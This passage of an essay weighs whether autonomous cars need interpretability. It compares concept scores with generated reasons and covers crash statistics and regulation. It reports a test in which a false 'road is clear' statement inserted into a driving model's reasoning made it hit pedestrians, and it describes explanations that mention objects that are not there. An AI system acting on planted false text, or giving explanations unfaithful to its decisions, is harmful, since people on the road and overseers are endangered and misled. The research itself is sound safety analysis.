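If α is 1 and the reason doubles the probability of the path, the reward is tanh(ln 2) = 0.6. If the reason makes no difference, the reward is zero. But a mistaken reason that doubles the probability of a bad path also gets 0.6. The ORION experiment suggests that meaningless text might raise the probability too. A second version of the reward addresses this by comparing the model's reason with one that implies a different manoeuvre.

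The system can also check whether the text matches the path while the car is driving, which is the subject of *Drive the Thoughts* (2026). If the text describes a stop but the path continues at full speed, the system could alert a safety driver or hand over to a backup planner. This would catch contradictions, but not a sentence that matches the path and gives the wrong cause.

### Sentences compared with concept scores

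Sentences are attractive mainly because nobody has to list the concepts in advance. A language model may generate a sentence that names a fallen crate, the lane it blocks and what the car will do about it. Passengers can read a sentence without knowing what "close to cyclist: 1%" means. Generating reasons may also improve driving in unusual situations. *Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning on difficult cases than a version that produced only paths, and 35% fewer departures from the road in simulation.

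But better driving doesn't show that the car uses its sentences to plan. Training on reasons could improve the model's internal representations even if the path it plans doesn't depend on the text. Manalu and colleagues describe earlier work in which the model still planned well without generating any reasoning.

Concept scores are easier to check than free text on the match test. An engineer can count how often "cyclist" is wrong, as the CW-Net researchers did for their concepts, but free text has to be interpreted first. Nguyen and colleagues used three language models to classify each explanation and took a majority vote, which agreed almost perfectly with people on 200 samples. Free text can name objects outside a fixed list of concepts, such as a crate, but it can also include invented ones. For pedestrians standing or walking in the car's lane, ORION's text mentioned things that weren't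 there about 50% to 72% of the time, and Alpamayo 1.5's did so 17% to 19%.

A strict bottleneck does better on the effect test, even with leakage. Nothing guarantees that a sentence affects the path, so an engineer has to edit the text and measure any change in the path for every new version of the model.

Giving the text more influence over the driving isn't always safer, either. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a false statement that the road was clear, Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. Without the false statement, it stopped every time. The statement had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane, presumably because the car was much more prominent in the images. A wrong concept score could cause the same kind of accident in a concept bottleneck model. Developers could limit the danger by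 letting text make the car more cautious but never less cautious, although false alarms would then cause unnecessary stops.

Concept scores have better evidence of usefulness so far, because people in the CW-Net studies had to predict what a car would do, while the studies of driving sentences measured only models. In a fair comparison, one group would see sentences, another concept scores and a third only the car's speed and steering, and all three would predict the next manoeuvre. The test should include scenes where the sentence is fluent but wrong, since that is when a passenger or safety driver is most likely to trust the car by mistake.

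## Does trustworthy autonomous driving require interpretability?

Concept scores and written reasons take work to build and more work to check, which raises the question of whether a self-driving car needs either. Interpretability here means that a person can find out, in human concepts, what inside the network determined a decision. Researchers often treat it as a condition for trust. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025) call explainability crucial to both trust and accountability in their review of the field, *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*.

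But people's trust in a car may not match how safe it is. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov et al., 2024) cites an American Automobile Association survey in which 68% of US drivers were wary of self-driving cars. A reassuring display might lower that figure without preventing any crashes. Here, a car is trustworthy only if people would be right to rely on it.

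### The argument for looking inside

The argument starts from the number of situations a car can encounter. If only 20 yes-or-no conditions mattered, such as whether it is raining, whether it is dark and whether a cyclist is ahead, they would combine in 2²⁰ ways, or more than a million. Many of these combinations call for the same response, but developers don't know in advance which ones a network will mishandle, and they can't test them all.

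Testers have to generalise from the tests they can run, and a car can pass a test for the wrong reason. In CW-Net's cyclist test, for example, the car stopped because a backup system intervened. The argument's conclusion is that someone must be able to inspect the reasons for the car's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

This conclusion also assumes that no other method would have exposed the wrong reason, which looks doubtful in the known cases. Engineers could have found the cyclist fault by running the planner in simulation with the backup system switched off. Researchers discovered that iPad ignored its rear camera by removing the camera's images, which doesn't require naming any feature. But someone has to think of running these tests, and in the cyclist case a low concept score made people suspicious. The argument therefore makes a good case that concepts help people suspect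 a fault, but a weaker case that only concepts can confirm it.

### Who needs an explanation, and how soon

Kuznietsov and colleagues discuss explanations for debugging, safety assurance, user trust and liability. An explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another, partly because the people involved have very different amounts of time.

| Use | What the person needs to know | Suitable explanation | Time available |
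|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults before release | Which part failed, and where else it might fail | A concept whose effect on the car's path engineers have tested | Hours or days |
| Supporting a safety case | Whether the car will behave as claimed in the intended conditions | Repeated tests with known error rates | Weeks, before each release |
| Helping a supervising driver | Whether to take over | A short, reliable warning | A second or two |
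| Establishing responsibility after a crash | What the car detected and did, and whether better design or testing would have prevented the crash | Recordings, reruns of the software and an account of how the company tested it | Months, if the car recorded the data |

An engineer looking for faults can tolerate a label that is often wrong, since a bad lead only wastes time. Labels must be more reliable in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a developer argues there that the car yields to cyclists because the planner recognises them, the concept "cyclist" becomes part of the evidence. The average precision of 23% in CW-Net's preprint would then be hard to defend. Retraining can also change what a direction represents, so the developer would have to repeat the checks for every release.

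A supervising driver has the least time to read an explanation. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres every second, and the driver may not need to know the cause of a problem to respond to it. The message "Take over" could be more useful than "close to cyclist: 1%". In a driverless robotaxi, nobody is there to read the warning, but remote staff may still benefit from an explanation. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, lets its cars contact a human agent for help in unusual situations.

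In *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, Patel (2026) found that 26 stakeholders differed in what they wanted to know about crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. The research plan *Explanations for Lawyers* treats the explanations lawyers need in litigation as a separate subject of study.

The Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2022) argues that responsibility is harder to assign when a system's decisions can't be explained. But a court may not need to understand the network. Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) draws a comparison with *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which a woman found a decomposing snail in her ginger beer. The manufacturer was responsible because its bottling process was unsafe, even though it could not have predicted the snail. A carmaker could similarly be negligent for testing or monitoring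 its cars badly, regardless of what the network's neurons represented.

### The case for judging the car by its driving

Authorities license human drivers after testing what they know and how they drive, without inspecting their brains. Drivers can explain their decisions afterwards, but those explanations are sometimes wrong, and getting a licence doesn't depend on their accuracy. If a self-driving car injures far fewer people than human drivers do, keeping it off the road until someone can interpret its network would lead to avoidable deaths.

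Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), an organisation of US state safety offices, takes this side. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he says people should judge self-driving cars by data from millions of miles, not by a viral video or an isolated incident. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he says people expect these cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

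Developers can also simulate a dangerous junction thousands of times, with different speeds and road users, instead of waiting for crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the vehicles. The system avoided every collision when it replaced the vehicle that started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other vehicle.

Outside testers can find faults too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of 14 basic driving competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous situations. Finding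 them didn't require labeling any neurons, though faults are easier to find in a system that crashes this often than in one that crashes once in a million miles.

Backup systems can catch some of the faults that testing misses. Suppose a planner mishandles 1 in 10,000 encounters with cyclists, and a backup fails in 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in 1 in 10 million encounters. But if half of the planner's failures happen because a shared perception system missed the cyclist, the backup will miss the cyclist in those cases too, and both will fail in about 1 in 20,000 encounters. An engineer can look for shared causes by disabling sensors and removing items from the list of detected objects, again without interpreting the network.

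The comparison with human drivers has a weakness. People have similar senses and habits, so an examiner can learn a lot from a short driving test about how someone will drive elsewhere. A network may drive perfectly in the test and then fail in a scene any person would find easy. A person's bad habit also affects only one car at a time, while a flaw in a network can affect a whole fleet. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) puts Waymo's fleet at nearly 4,000 vehicles. These are good reasons to test a network much more thoroughly than a learner driver, but they don't show that the testing has to include its internal concepts.

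### What the crash comparisons establish

Waymo has by far the best crash evidence because it publishes its mileage. The newest peer-reviewed comparison on its website, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2025) summarises the results. The company's dashboard now applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles.

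Two other comparisons involve the insurance industry. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, published its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

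| Comparison | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury crashes: 92% fewer with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists, 96% fewer between vehicles at intersections |
| Waymo's dashboard, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer bodily-injury claims |
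| IIHS | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police, 81% fewer injury crashes |

IIHS first had to sort the crash reports, because companies report scrapes that ordinary drivers never would. Its researchers read 736 reports from several companies and judged that people would have reported only 22% of the incidents to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the crashes that people would have reported. At 4.06 such crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 203 in 50 million miles.

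The comparisons have limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the IIHS study, and that cars without passengers have fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down 82%. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. He adds that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted.

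Infobae reports another objection, that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The Swiss Re study's findings partly address this, since Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than recent human-driven models with modern driver assistance.

The results also vary by place. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven too few miles for a reliable estimate. The results also cover only Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company that files federal crash reports, but it has no mileage data, so it can compare which types of crash are most common but not how often the cars crash.

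There is very strong evidence that Waymo's service causes far fewer injuries than average human driving on the streets where it operates. An organisation with no stake in Waymo found much the same reduction in injury crashes as the company did. But a crash rate describes the whole service, including the backup systems, the remote staff and the choice of streets, so it can't show whether the network recognises cyclists or something else is protecting them.

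### Rare events and new software

For rare events, even 271 million miles isn't much. If a type of crash happens at an average rate *r* per million miles, the probability of seeing none in *m* million miles is

*P*(none) = e^(−*rm*)

If serious-injury crashes happen at a rate of *r* per million miles, the chance of driving *m* million miles without one falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. A fleet that has driven *m* million miles without such a crash can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below 3/*m*. The human benchmark on Waymo's dashboard is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new software release would need about 14 million miles without one to show that it does better. Waymo drove roughly 3.5 to 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so the whole fleet could drive that far in about four weeks.

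Detecting that a release is worse than the previous one is much harder. The dashboard's figures imply about 3 serious-injury crashes so far, where human drivers would have had about 58. If an update doubled Waymo's rate, the company would expect 6 over another 271 million miles. But there would be about an 8% chance of 6 or more crashes even at the old rate, so that distance might not be enough to reveal the change.

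A specific hazard can be even rarer. Suppose the new release mishandles cargo that has fallen onto the road, in a situation that arises once every 100 million miles. The fleet then has an 87% chance of driving 14 million miles without encountering it. Simulation helps if someone has thought to include fallen cargo in the tests.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It mostly pools data from all its software releases, since separating them would make the results less certain. It also says that it uses its safety case, not the crash data, to decide beforehand whether a release is "safe enough".

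A developer may also act on a hazard before it shows up in the crash data. According to *Data*, in the Arizona Daily Star, Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix. Waymo apparently had other evidence, and an explanation of the network could in principle provide such evidence. Before any car has driven into a closed lane, an engineer might learn that the concept "lane closed" barely affects the planned path. But the engineer would still have to show that checking the concept predicts failures better than simulating more construction sites does.

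Crash data can also show a pattern without showing its cause. Jacobs reports that a larger share of crashes happened in the dark for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, even though some of the cars' sensors don't need light. The cars may do more of their driving at night, or the network may handle dark scenes worse. Night-time mileage would help determine which explanation is right, and if the network is at fault, a concept method might help find out why.

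### When an explanation makes a driver less careful

An accurate explanation can still reduce safety. A driver who spends two seconds reading a screen at 50 km/h travels 28 metres without watching the road. *Explainability in Automated Driving* criticises existing methods for describing causes and effects in the software while neglecting how people think and feel as they supervise a car. A safety driver's attention changes over a long shift, so a display that helps in the first hour may go unread in the fourth.

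A display that gives only correct warnings can still reduce safety if drivers trust it too much. Suppose a planner is about to make a dangerous mistake in 1,000 encounters. Without a display, an attentive driver catches 900 of the mistakes. With a display, the driver gets a correct warning in 600 of the encounters and responds to every one, but has come to rely on the display and catches only half of the other 400 mistakes. The driver now catches 800 in total, 100 fewer than without the display.

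These numbers are invented, and a display that prompted the driver to look up could instead raise the total. But the unjustified trust that Furby and colleagues found is a reason for developers to measure how many dangerous mistakes drivers catch with and without the display, rather than only ask them whether they understand the car better.

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025) describe everyday-language explanations of a driverless car's decisions as promising. Passengers usually can't take over, so an explanation is less likely to distract them than it would a driver. It may make them more comfortable, but that isn't evidence that the car is safe.

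### What the rules ask for

Rules on automated driving often require records and safety evidence, and people easily confuse both with an explanation of the network. Suppose a car hits a cyclist. Its recorder shows that automated driving was on, that the cyclist was on the list of detected objects 2.1 seconds before the impact, and that the car didn't brake. The company's safety evidence shows that earlier versions braked in 9,990 of 10,000 simulated encounters. Neither the recording nor the simulation results explain why the planner kept the car going this time.

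UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to log events such as activation of the system, requests for the driver to take over and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. The UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems relies mainly on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests and monitoring after release. None of these measures requires a manufacturer to explain what a direction in its network represents.

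EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles take a similar approach. The EU's AI Act sets transparency duties for high-risk AI, but it largely leaves cars to vehicle-approval law, where regulators must take those duties into account when they write new rules. Omeiza and colleagues cite Article 12 of the EU's data protection regulation as a reason for requiring explanations from cars, but that article covers how organisations inform people about the use of their personal data, so it only weakly supports a duty to explain why a car braked.

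EU liability law may have more influence, because it gives companies a reason to invest in explanations even though it doesn't require them. Under the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is so complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption, and would have a better chance of doing so if it could explain the car's decision.

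Some legal scholars want the EU to go further and require self-driving cars to be designed to be explainable. They argue that explanations affect what each side can prove, and therefore who pays. The manufacturer usually knows far more than the victim, and a duty to share explanations would narrow that gap even if the car drove no better. But the law would also have to require evidence that the explanations are faithful. Otherwise, a company could comply with fluent sentences like ORION's, which agreed with the car's braking even though their meaning had no effect on it.

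The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for how cars behave. Its safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. Careful drivers are a more demanding benchmark than the average driver Waymo uses, because the average includes careless drivers. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. In consultations before the Act, the National Physical Laboratory recommended that investigators should be able to interrogate a car's decision-making system after an incident, and that its decisions must be explainable.

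US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and regulators can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Companies that run automated cars must report crashes, but ConsumerAffairs notes that they generally don't have to disclose their mileage. IIHS wants them to be required to. This would be an easy way to make safety easier to judge, since researchers could then calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

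Industry standards cover AI in more detail, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. When Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed the field, existing standards had no explicit acceptance criteria for AI functions and no specific guidance on designing them. ISO/PAS 8800, which was still in development then, fills part of this gap. Published in December 2024, it describes how to build and support a safety argument for AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 lists what the safety case for an entire automated vehicle has to address, without prescribing one technique or a passing score. A developer can use concept tests as evidence under either standard, but can also use other evidence.

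A regulator could require explanations without requiring access to the network. Esposito argues in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* that explaining is a form of communication and doesn't necessarily make a system transparent. A company could answer an investigator's questions by rerunning a crash with the cyclist moved half a metre or the rain removed. The answers would be faithful to how the system behaves in those cases, because they come from running it. The investigator would learn what would have made the car brake, which may be all a court needs.

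### Who benefits from each answer

Companies on both sides of the debate have money at stake. Waymo has the most driverless miles, so it gains if regulators judge cars by their crash records. Infobae reports that the company hopes its figures will help persuade sceptics, and some large US cities are still reluctant to allow its cars. Waymo also produced the peer-reviewed comparison, although outside researchers can check it against public crash reports. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who led the writing of UL 4600, warns that dashboards of overall figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures and minor incidents.

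Motional helped develop CW-Net and has far less public evidence of driverless safety than Waymo, so it benefits if explanations are given more weight. NVIDIA offers carmakers models that produce written reasons, along with the chips to run them. Academics who study explanations also benefit from the claim that cars need them. These interests don't make their results wrong, but they are a reason to rely more on IIHS's crash analysis and on tests of explanations by people who didn't develop them.

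### Useful, necessary or sufficient

The argument from rare situations supports the claim that interpretability is useful, but not that it is necessary. Concept methods can point engineers to a fault before it causes a crash, even in situations too rare for crash statistics to cover. Showing that interpretability is necessary would require an example of a dangerous fault that simulation, tests that remove inputs, and independent backups couldn't realistically have exposed. The published driving studies don't contain a clear one. Such faults may still exist, and they would be hard to recognise without a way to look inside the network.

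The argument from responsibility supports a narrower claim, that a court needs an explanation of a network's choice if it has to decide why the network chose one path over another. Most cases will probably depend on what the car did and how the company tested it, and recordings and reruns matter more for those questions. Explanations help a supervising driver only if they improve the driver's decisions in time, and a plain warning may do that better.

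Waymo's record is strong evidence against the claim that a car must be interpretable to be safer than an average human driver. It's weaker evidence about other companies, new cities or the next software release. A newcomer that has driven 1 million miles without a serious injury can claim only that its rate is below 3 per million miles, 14 times the human benchmark. It has to rely on simulation, track tests and its safety case, so a well-tested explanation is more useful to it than to Waymo.

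No argument supports the claim that interpretability is sufficient for trustworthy autonomous driving. Anyone can read Autoware.Universe's source code, yet the system still crashed every few hundred miles. Source code isn't an explanation of a trained network, but even with a perfect explanation, engineers would only know what to repair. In the cyclist test, even once it was known that the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists, someone still had to add them and test whether the car would brake.
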